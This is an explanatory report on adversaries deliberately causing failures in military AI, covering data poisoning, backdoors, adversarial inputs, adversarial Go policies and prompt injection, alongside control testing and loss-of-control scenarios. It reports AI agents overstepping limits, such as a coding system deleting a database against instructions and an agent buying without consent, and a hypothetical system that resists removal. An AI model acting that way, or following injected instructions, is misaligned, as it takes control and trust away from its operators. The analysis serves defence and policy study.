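# AI failures deliberately caused by adversaries: counter-AI operations and loss-of-control risk

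## What counter-AI operations and loss of control are

A counter-AI operation is a deliberate action to deceive, corrupt, disable or take over another party's AI system. As governments bring AI into intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning, their rivals gain a reason to interfere with it. Sometimes a rival benefits most from leaving the system running and making it fail at a chosen moment. The most serious failure of this kind would be a loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it.

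Automated weapons also fail without enemy interference. On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In early April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts. Both times, the system mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile.

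The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the loss of the Tornado to a series of small faults. The Patriot computer classified incoming tracks based partly on their flight profile and on whether the aircraft answered an electronic query, known as "identification friend or foe". Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar sets, covered the many types available worldwide instead of the threat Iraq posed, and the Tornado fitted them as it began its descent. The aircraft's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had limited information about the airspace. They had about a minute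 to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

No Iraqi action caused any of this. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, pointed in its report on Patriot's performance to the number of encounters. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable error could occur. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is roughly one in 20,000, but nobody was trying to produce the error that month. An enemy who had worked out how the system erred could have tried to cause a shoot-down at a time it chose, and the accident rate would not have shown how likely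 it was to succeed.

### Failures with and without an attacker

People wrote Patriot's classification criteria, so investigators could later read them and see that they were too broad. Most current AI systems have no such rules to read. Developers train a neural network by running it on large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it produces the right outputs. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says a network can have up to trillions of weights, and that engineers cannot simply inspect the code to learn what the system will do. In deployment, the trained model is used on inputs its developers did not choose. An attacker can interfere before deployment, by tampering with the training data or the stored weights, or afterwards, by shaping the system's inputs. An attacker can also use cruder methods, such as cutting the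 system's communications or power.

A *spontaneous failure* occurs without any adversary, through error, unfamiliar conditions or misalignment. An *induced failure* is one that an adversary deliberately causes. In a *benign environment*, nobody chooses inputs, data or timing to make the system fail, so every failure is spontaneous. The airspace over Kuwait in March 2003 was part of a war zone, but it was benign in this sense for the Patriot's classification criteria, because nobody was working against them.

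*Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of objectives other than those its developers or operators intended. CNAS gives the example of an agent trained to run through obstacle courses to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right, which its training had not distinguished from getting the coin.

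Systems can also fail without having a wrong objective. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, calls this "pure malfunction". Its example is a rare string of characters that users found could make the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 respond erratically. When asked what the string referred to, one model explained the word "distribute".

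Both flaws arose without an attacker, but anyone who learns of such a flaw can exploit it. An opponent who knows that the agent always goes right can predict where it will be. Spontaneous and induced failures therefore differ in their circumstances, but the underlying weakness may be the same. CNAS observes that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same detection tools apply to both. The shared tools help defenders, but the similar behaviour means that an operator may be unable to tell whether anyone caused a system to misbehave. One firm difference, according to CNAS, is that misalignment can arise from training alone and may get worse as systems become more capable.

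### Safety and security

Engineers usually divide these problems between two fields, AI safety and AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

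They illustrate the division with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob repeats the computation on what he receives. If noise on the line has garbled the text, the two numbers will normally differ. But if Eve intercepts the message, she can rewrite it and attach a fresh checksum, and Bob's check will pass. To prevent this, Alice needs a code computed with a secret key that only she and Bob hold. The checksum works against noise but fails against Eve because she knows how it works, and much the same is true of any test of an AI system that an opponent can study.

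An induced failure is hard to classify in this scheme. The operator did not want the harm, which makes it look like a safety problem, but the attacker did, which makes it look like a security problem. Lin and colleagues partly allow for this. A security breach can cause a safety failure, as when someone hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes, and a safety flaw such as a predictable bias can give an attacker something to exploit. This explanation fits attacks that involve a breach better than those in which the attacker breaks into nothing but arranges a situation that the system handles badly by itself. After such an attack, a security audit might find every password and server intact, and the system might have passed a safety test based on ordinary use.

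Official categories have the same gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists cyberattacks under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions". Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises malicious use as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm, and a malfunction as a system failing or operating outside its intended parameters. "Malicious use" is a poor fit for an adversary who corrupts someone else's model, because the adversary need not use any AI. "Malfunction" describes the failure but omits that someone caused it deliberately.

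Work on loss of control also tends to leave out who caused it. A footnote in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains "unintentional" loss of control as loss that humans do not intend, which leaves out attackers who do intend it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and all seven describe the AI system's behaviour. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that insiders or state-affiliated actors might cause misalignment or malfunction through adversarial inputs, meaning inputs designed to make a model go wrong, but leave the specifics out of scope. These are reasonable ways to limit a piece of work. Whether alignment research as a whole underrates deliberate attack is a separate, disputed question.

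### Degrees of loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2026 international report's definition, as adopted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), is stricter. Systems must "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

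The word "anyone" in the international definition matters when there is an adversary. If an enemy takes over a fleet of drones, the enemy controls them, so under a literal reading no loss of control has occurred. The drones' owners would surely disagree. Older military usage would count this as a loss of control. Stix and colleagues found American defence documents in which the term can mean an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. For induced failures, it therefore makes more sense to ask whether the people responsible for the system can still direct, correct or stop it.

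Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that people can lose it by degrees, through failures of sensing, decision or intervention, without any AI gaining control. This definition suits sabotage well, since a commander whose sensors have been blinded has lost some control over events even if every machine still follows its instructions. But it is so broad that an ordinary outage may count as a partial loss of control, and the term no longer singles out the cases that worry people most.

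Stix and colleagues offer a more practical scale. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 concrete enough for their economic damage to be estimated. They placed each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and from this they derived three degrees of loss of control.

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. One AI coding system deleted an entire database although its user had told it not to change anything. OpenAI's Operator agent, asked only to find the cheapest option, went ahead and made a purchase without asking for consent.
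- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, called "CyberChain Reaction", an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and the system resists removal when people pull it offline. An AI system that escalates a military conflict into mutual bombing would also belong here.
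- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from a US government risk assessment. They argue that deviations should not count as loss of control proper, since none of the concrete scenarios in the literature involves so little damage.

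Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but very hard to end. They list such cases as a topic for future research. An attacker may want such an event. For example, blinding an air-defence network for one hour could decide a battle, even though the network might work normally the next morning.

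Most induced failures are errors or outages, not loss of control. If an attacker tricks an image classifier into mistaking a truck for a tank, the operators can discard the output or switch the classifier off. If an attacker jams a data link or destroys a computing centre, the system stops rather than running out of control. Even the Patriot shoot-downs would count as errors if an enemy had caused them. The deaths were irreversible, but the crew decided whether to launch, and the Army could have ordered its batteries to hold fire at any time. To reach the bounded degree of loss of control, an attack would have to leave a capable system running, with wide access and the power to act, after its operators had lost the means to correct or stop it.

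### Strategic stability and the kinds of escalation

An error that lasts only a minute can do enormous harm if a government responds to it with force. Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states feel no pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, stresses that war remains possible under this condition, but only as a deliberate choice. The essay warns that AI-based early-warning systems might be vulnerable to hacking or spoofing. It also describes a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet warning system indicated an American nuclear attack but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. That system used no machine learning, and nobody had tampered with it.

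The RAND Corporation's monograph *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. One side may not see the threshold. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one target only because they suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw their first use as a major escalation.

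The monograph distinguishes three kinds of escalation. *Accidental escalation* follows from an event that nobody in command intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. *Inadvertent escalation* follows from an intended act whose effect the actor did not foresee. When United Nations forces advanced into North Korea in 1950, their leaders had dismissed the possibility that China would enter the war. *Deliberate escalation* is a choice to cross a threshold in the hope of gaining an advantage, as when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

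Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. Threats can deter a government from escalating deliberately. They do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, because the government does not realise that it is making a choice. Governments can reduce that risk by better understanding what the other side would find intolerable. Accidents mostly begin at the front line, and armed forces reduce them through reliable equipment, training and rules of engagement.

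An induced failure can involve all three at once. Suppose a state feeds false signals to a rival's air defences, intending only to confuse them, and a battery responds by shooting down an aircraft. The attacker did not foresee the shoot-down, the battery's government did not intend it, and the aircraft's owner may now retaliate deliberately. *Dangerous Thresholds* notes that deliberate escalation based on a false report resembles an accident in some ways, and it cites a case in which nobody was deceiving anyone. In August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin defended themselves for hours against North Vietnamese attacks that never took place. The United States responded with air strikes on North Vietnamese naval facilities, and within days Congress had authorised President Johnson to use force in defence of South Vietnam.

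## What armed forces plan to do to rival AI, and how they protect their own

One reason to expect attacks on military AI is how much armed forces now rely on it. In Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in early 2026, US Central Command ran Anthropic's model Claude inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Together they generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Maven is a decision-support system, which analyses information and recommends actions to a human who formally decides. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven had more than 50,000 users and had helped cut targeting timelines from days to seconds (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026).

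Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems, according to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026), which also cites a report that Iran used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. When software proposes targets at this speed, people have little time to check each one from scratch. An enemy who could plant false targets in the data might therefore misdirect a large part of a campaign.

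That gives rivals a motive, which is weaker evidence than a plan. In The Cipher Brief, a former official who led the CIA's digital transformation states flatly that adversaries will target AI systems, but gives no military example. Published military writing, exercises and equipment on sale are better evidence of plans.

### Chinese plans

In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, Watson (2026) explains that Chinese strategists expect AI to be used throughout command, information processing and operational planning, which they call "intelligentized warfare". The People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses the term "counter-AI warfare" for what it would do to an opponent's AI systems. An article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, divides this task into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing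 to deceive*.

Attacks on data change what the opposing system perceives or learns. Troops can feed it junk, slip corrupted examples into its training material, or disguise a vehicle as another type. The disguise uses coatings and emitters to fool cameras, radar and heat sensors, and also imitates the other vehicle's engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms exploit weak spots in the model, for instance with inputs that send it on long, fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power are either "hard kill", meaning physical or cyber strikes on data centres and their links, or "soft kill", meaning flooding the area with electromagnetic noise to keep the enemy's limited processors busy with clutter.

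*PLA Daily* recommends attacking all three at once. One likely reason is that operators who doubt one sensor normally compare it with another, which they cannot do if the links are jammed. Much of the scheme requires no access to the enemy's computers. PLA analysts advise commanders to manoeuvre in unexpected ways, since a model trained on familiar patterns tends to predict more of the same.

Any actual war plans are secret, so it is hard to know how far these writings bind anyone. A newspaper article is not an operational plan, and Chinese authors classify the attacks differently from one another. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution, adversarial inputs and backdoors (behaviour implanted in a model that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears) as kinds of soft kill, while the newspaper's scheme would put them under data and algorithms. Chinese officers seem to agree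 that a rival's AI is a target, but appear to be still working out the doctrine.

The PLA has also rehearsed this kind of deception. Defense One describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, in which the Red Force commander scattered decoy guns over the range, together with what he called "professional stand-ins" that reproduced the signatures of real units and troops. The Blue Force, playing the enemy, fired at them in waves because its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified them as real. This gave away the positions of Blue's own guns. When Blue's units started to move to avoid return fire, exercise control called a halt and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

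The misidentification alone would have wasted some of Blue's ammunition. Blue lost its guns because it acted on the error, and Red had prepared for Blue to do so. Red did not need to break into any of Blue's computers.

But the exercise is weak evidence about AI. The explanation comes from the winning commander, and Defense One does not report how many decoys the software accepted or compare the result with that of a Blue Force without AI. Armies fooled human observers with dummy guns and tanks in the Second World War, so Red's ruse might have worked just as well against people studying the same images. The exercise does show that at least one Chinese commander has practised deceiving an AI-assisted opponent, and that the PLA was pleased enough with the result to talk about it.

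Chinese forces are also preparing for adversaries to deceive them. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, which pilots had to tell apart. A 2024 Chinese study describes how an unmanned underwater vehicle could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. *PLA Daily* has also warned that commanders may come to depend on their machines. It recommends war games that include deception, in which instructors can see when officers override bad advice and ask them why.

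Chinese companies sell equipment that would suit these plans. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and JX Gauss offers full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Chengdu M&S Electronics lists equipment that generates false target signals. RealAI's RealSafe software automatically builds test cases designed to fool a model. RealAI sells it for defence, but an attacker could also use such a tool to find a model's weaknesses. Company catalogues are little evidence of whether the PLA has bought these products or whether they work against modern sensors. Inflatable decoys would have a market even if nobody used AI.

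### American proposals

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that the United States secretly poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military models. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change what a model learns. The aim would be to make the rival models misclassify American equipment or misread a battlefield. Conti thinks using a recruited insider on the rival's side would be the most effective method, but also the most difficult and dangerous.

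Conti bases his legal argument on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the US government does not openly acknowledge its role. The president must approve such an action in a formal finding, and Congress must be notified. Conti argues that corrupting a rival's reconnaissance or targeting model fits this definition. An intelligence agency could lead the operation with technical help from the military, an arrangement he compares to the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. He also argues that it could take place in peacetime, as preparation for a possible war. The Pentagon's manual on intelligence activities does not list particular cyber techniques, and he takes it to permit poisoning under the proper authorities.

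Conti does not think the law of armed conflict formally binds such peacetime operations, but he would follow its principles as a matter of policy. The principle of distinction would limit the poisoners to systems with military purposes. Proportionality would require them to design the corruption to take effect only in clearly defined military situations, and necessity would require them to expect a concrete military advantage.

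The argument from proportionality is the weakest. Conti concedes that poisoning may only make a misidentification more likely, not guarantee one. He also counts enemy misfires and miscalculations among the benefits, but an attacker who can only shift probabilities cannot guarantee where a misfire will land. He recognizes part of this problem, noting that a rival might keep using a corrupted system, that the system might kill civilians, and that the rival might then blame the United States. He adds that American forces are especially exposed to the same tactic because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

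This dependence on outside data would make poisoning hard to confine to armies. Bresnick and Probasco warn that corrupting data as a military strategy could also have profound consequences for civilians who use data.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the United States is already doing what Conti, a lawyer, recommends, because the essay is not policy and a successful covert programme would leave no public trace. Official documents do show an interest in fighting rival AI. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. One of the seven priority projects, Swarm Forge, is meant to discover and test new ways of "fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities". The memorandum does not say whether "against" includes corrupting a rival's models or only shooting down its drones.

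### Deception in wartime

Armed forces have already physically attacked computing facilities in war. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in the first days of Epic Fury. Attempts to deceive AI-assisted sensors are harder to document.

In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, satellite images showed car tyres laid over the wings of Russian bombers parked at an air base. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tyres as a cheap way to defeat computer vision, saying that many models have trouble recognising an aircraft covered in them. Her view is informed, but it does not establish that any Ukrainian drone or missile missed a bomber because of the tyres.

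To confirm such a case, an investigator would have to know that the weapon used a trained model, that the model misclassified the target, and that the disguise, rather than smoke, weather or jamming, caused the error. Only the deceived army is likely to have records showing this, and publishing them would tell the enemy that the trick works. The deceiving side has as much reason to keep quiet. Decoys are common in Ukraine, and Defense One traces some of the PLA's interest in deception to that war. But a missile that hits a dummy launcher may have flown to coordinates that a person chose from a photograph. The public record therefore shows much more about what armed forces intend than about how often they succeed.

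### Research on defences

The United States has funded research on these attacks for years. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), which dealt mainly with adversarial inputs. Defences at the time tended to stop one known attack and fail against others, so the programme looked for more general ones. It also paid for shared tools for testing defences, which the researchers released to the public. One, Armory, runs standard attacks against a proposed defence. Another, APRICOT, is a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places.

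Tests of this kind can show that a defence is bad more easily than they can show that it is good. A defence has failed if any standard attack succeeds, but even if it stops them all, an opponent may still invent an attack that is not in the collection.

IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, tested for backdoors in a different way in its TrojAI programme. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained large sets of models, some clean and some with a hidden trigger. Research teams submitted software to tell them apart without being shown the trigger, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones included language models. Some detectors looked for statistical traces in a model's weights, and others tried to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that changed the model's behaviour.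 NIST could score the results because it had planted the backdoors itself. A defence ministry that buys a model from a supplier cannot check a detector's result this way, and a clean result may only mean that the attacker used a method the detector does not cover.

Both programmes mostly tested models on their own, outside the weapons and command posts in which soldiers would use them. DARPA's later programme SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to fill that gap by building a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The team will try poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft on AI-enabled air and ground systems in realistic conditions. These tests are much closer to a real attack, in which an opponent can combine a visual trick with jamming or a cyber intrusion. Their realism also makes the results more sensitive. A detailed account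 of how the red team defeated an American drone would help anyone planning to do the same, so the most useful findings will probably stay classified.

The Cipher Brief quotes NIST researchers who judged in 2024 that the available defences offered no robust assurance that they would fully mitigate the risks. Defence is also harder because, according to the former CIA official, agencies often keep their AI developers and security teams apart, and few people know both fields.

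### Speed against testing

Pentagon policy turned towards faster deployment while researchers were looking for weaknesses. The January memorandum requires the forces to be able to use the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. The memorandum also says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

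It does not define alignment. The phrase appears in a paragraph about the pace of adoption, so it could conceivably refer to agreement among Pentagon offices. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes the phrase to mean the alignment of AI systems, and reports that the Navy makes the same trade-off in its strategy. If that reading is right, the department is willing to field models that may be somewhat misaligned.

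Security is one argument for replacing models quickly. The memorandum refers to releasing updates faster than an enemy can adapt, and an attack tuned to one model may well fail on its replacement. If a force used the same model for five years, its opponents would have plenty of time to study it. But each new model gives adversaries another chance to plant a backdoor, and a 30-day deadline leaves little time to look for one. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, its operators will learn to distrust it and work around it.

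The trade-off also looks different if an enemy can make a model less aligned. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) warns that malicious actors could induce misalignment in a military model, and that this could lead to a loss of control. A department that accepts imperfect alignment in exchange for speed is presumably thinking of flaws that arise on their own. The unclassified memorandum does not discuss the poisoning or deception of American models, though its classified annex may.

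Three weeks earlier, Congress had taken a more cautious approach in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. Five of its sections relate to the testing and protection of AI.

| Section | What it requires | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for the department's AI, and a report on threats and protective measures | Report by 31 August 2026 |
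| 1513 | A security framework for AI systems, which contractors must also follow | Progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | A team to write a standard way of assessing AI models, followed by assessments of major systems | Team by 1 June 2026, standard by 1 June 2027, assessments by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | A steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI | Committee by 1 April 2026, report by 31 January 2027 |
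| 6603 | Testing standards for AI models in the intelligence agencies | None stated |

Section 1513 deals with sabotage most directly. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that its framework must cover insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering. The department must also weigh these protections against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and given the January memorandum, Basumallik and colleagues expect it to put speed first.

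Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA contains the central testing duty. ETO AGORA's public archive of AI laws reproduces it in full as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The assessment standard must include performance measures, testing procedures and security requirements, but the section does not require anyone to attack a model to see how it fails. The section defines a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems, used for the most consequential purposes, may have fewer users.

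Section 1535 requires "counter-artificial intelligence strategies" from its committee. The full text, in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), shows that these are for defending against rivals' use of advanced AI, not for protecting American AI from sabotage. But the committee must also assess whether humans will be able to override advanced AI in military command, which bears directly on loss of control.

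ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* lists nine qualities for the intelligence agencies to test for, including safety, fairness and trustworthiness. It does not list resistance to attack separately, although a strict tester could include it under safety or trustworthiness. The section also calls for secure computing environments where agencies can try models before buying them. That would help agencies catch hidden flaws in a supplier's model, if the testers know what to look for.

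Little public information shows how far the Pentagon has carried out these duties. Basumallik and colleagues report that, as of 30 June 2026, no public material showed whether the section 1535 committee existed, three months after the deadline for creating it. The law does not require the department to announce the committee and gives it no staff or budget of its own. Stanley, whose office must lead the section 1533 team, did not mention the team when he testified in May, about two weeks before it was due, but it may still have been formed on time. Section 1533 gives the department until June 2027 to set an assessment standard and does not require it to have assessed any system by the end of 2026.

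Meanwhile, the number of models to test is growing faster than the means to test them. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, the work of ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but named no office to do it and provided no money. The Pentagon's priority projects were due to give their first demonstrations in July, but the department missed that deadline too.

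In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon's AI office had trouble with collaboration and staffing in its oversight of responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. That month, the office had filled only three of the 10 posts authorised for that oversight, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Others in the armed services and intelligence agencies also test AI, but some of that work is secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether anyone seriously tried to poison, deceive or hijack the models behind the Iran campaign before commanders began to rely on them.

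## Deceiving an AI system while it is in use

Deception usually requires less access than other attacks on an AI system. The attacker changes the model's input rather than the model itself, for example by painting a vehicle, creating a false radar echo or hiding a sentence in an email. The software then runs as its developers built it but produces the wrong output.

### Adversarial inputs

Developers train a model by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. They do this by adjusting the weights. To make an adversarial input, an attacker uses the same mathematics in reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input so that the loss rises. In symbols, the attacker's problem is:

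$$\max_{d \in D} \; L\big(f(x + d),\, y\big)$$

- *x* is the original input, such as a photograph of a tank stored as a list of pixel values.
- *d* is the change that the attacker adds to it.
- *D* is the set of permitted changes, meaning those that the attacker is able to make.
- *f* is the trained model, so *f*(*x* + *d*) is its output for the altered photograph.
- *y* is the correct answer, here "tank".
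- *L* is the loss, which grows as the output moves away from *y*.

The attacker searches *D* for the change that makes *L* as large as possible. Trying every change would take far too long. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes the usual shortcut. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel, and shifts the pixels in the directions that raise the loss. Each shift can be too small for a person to notice, but thousands of them together can change the output. Researchers have 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern that made a vision program classify it as a rifle.

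Whether such an attack is practical depends largely on *D*. In many academic experiments, the attacker may change any pixel slightly. A real enemy can rarely edit the images inside another army's camera, and an enemy who had broken into the network carrying those images could do worse damage than altering pixels. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked what an attacker could achieve with physical means such as paint, stickers and reflective surfaces.

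### RAND's feasibility study

The RAND researchers imagined a near-future conflict in which one side, Blue, searches for a valuable asset belonging to the other side, Red. Blue uses cameras, radar imagery and intercepted signals. People can review only a small share of this material, so AI sorts it and a person checks what the software flags. Red can try to hide the asset or deploy decoys to overwhelm the reviewers. The study covers only hiding. Hiding has an advantage here because reviewers can't correct the software's mistake if it never flags the asset.

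The first experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know about a model. The researchers trained a small classifier to sort images into ten categories. It got 73% of its test images right, compared with about 10% for random guessing. They then attacked it with five levels of knowledge. An attacker who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data had to develop the attack on a substitute model, but still cut accuracy to 18%. Secrecy did little to protect this model, though the researchers caution that results may differ for others.

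Attacks that worked on a computer were much harder to carry out in the field. A drone filmed a Jeep driving through high desert, with and without printed patterns designed to confuse the detection software. The researchers gave Red perfect knowledge of the three models they used. When they added the patterns digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patterns had some effect at around 100 feet, where the software detected the Jeep as two objects, but from higher up the camera could not capture the patterns clearly. A real surveillance aircraft might film from 250 kilometres away. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Red would then plausibly need patterns at least the size of football fields, which are too large for moving vehicles.

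They add that even if a pattern worked on 99% of video frames, Blue would still identify the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This calculation assumes that the software's failures in different frames are independent. But consecutive frames look much alike, so the failures would probably cluster, and the vehicle might go unidentified for longer than 3.3 seconds.

The researchers also examined synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected as the sensor moves and works at night and through vegetation. In a simulation, they placed a corner reflector on each vehicle. The reflectors were cheap, about a foot wide, and showed up as bright spots. The software's score for finding and identifying vehicles fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect, and retraining the model to cope with reflectors brought its score back to 56%.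 The bright spots would also draw attention to the vehicles Red wanted to hide.

Sensor spoofing, or feeding a sensor false signals, may offer Red more. With a suitable emitter, Red could add noise or false information anywhere in the radar image, but it would have to track Blue's sensor very accurately, and the RAND team did not test whether this would work. A false radar signal can also deceive human analysts, so Zhang and colleagues see no operational reason to use one that fools only the AI.

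The study's main conclusion is that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, because cheaper and more effective methods often exist. An adversarial pattern might be worth using if the attacker knows a good deal about the model, can predict the distance and angle of view, and expects that no person or second sensor will observe the object. Otherwise, ordinary camouflage is likely to be the better choice. Conventional decoys may well be better than adversarial ones too, although the study did not test decoys. The inflatable vehicles that Chinese companies already sell do not depend on the details of a particular model.

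How long an attack keeps working matters too. The study compares AI deception to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and the side that reacted faster gained an advantage. Blue must first notice the attack, through luck, spot checks or statistical alerts. It might then need days or weeks to develop a software fix, but only hours to install it. Quick repairs therefore help much more against a trick that Red uses every day than against one it saves for a decisive moment.

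### Superhuman Go programs

A model can be extremely good at its task and still be easy for an adversary to defeat. The best-known demonstration is in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, then a state-of-the-art Go AI. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well.

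Go leaves an attacker little room for deception because both players see the whole board and every move must be legal. *D* therefore contains only ordinary moves, but the attack still succeeded. It also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn the method and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help.

The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of an attack so that it learns to resist them. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained this way against their attack still had the core weakness.

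KataGo's results against normal opponents would not have revealed the problem, because normal opponents try to play well. A military model that has performed well in exercises might have a similar weakness if the people playing the enemy behaved much as its developers expected. The comparison is limited because the researchers could practise against KataGo as often as they liked, while an enemy would rarely have that kind of access to a classified targeting system.

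### Prompt injection

An attacker may not need to search for a strange pattern to deceive a language model, because an instruction in plain English can be enough. The model receives one stream of text that contains the developer's rules, the user's request, and any emails, web pages or files it retrieves. Developers label the parts and train the model to give some of them priority, but the model still has to infer which sentences to obey and which to treat only as information. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in the retrieved material, and the model follows them as if its operator had given them.

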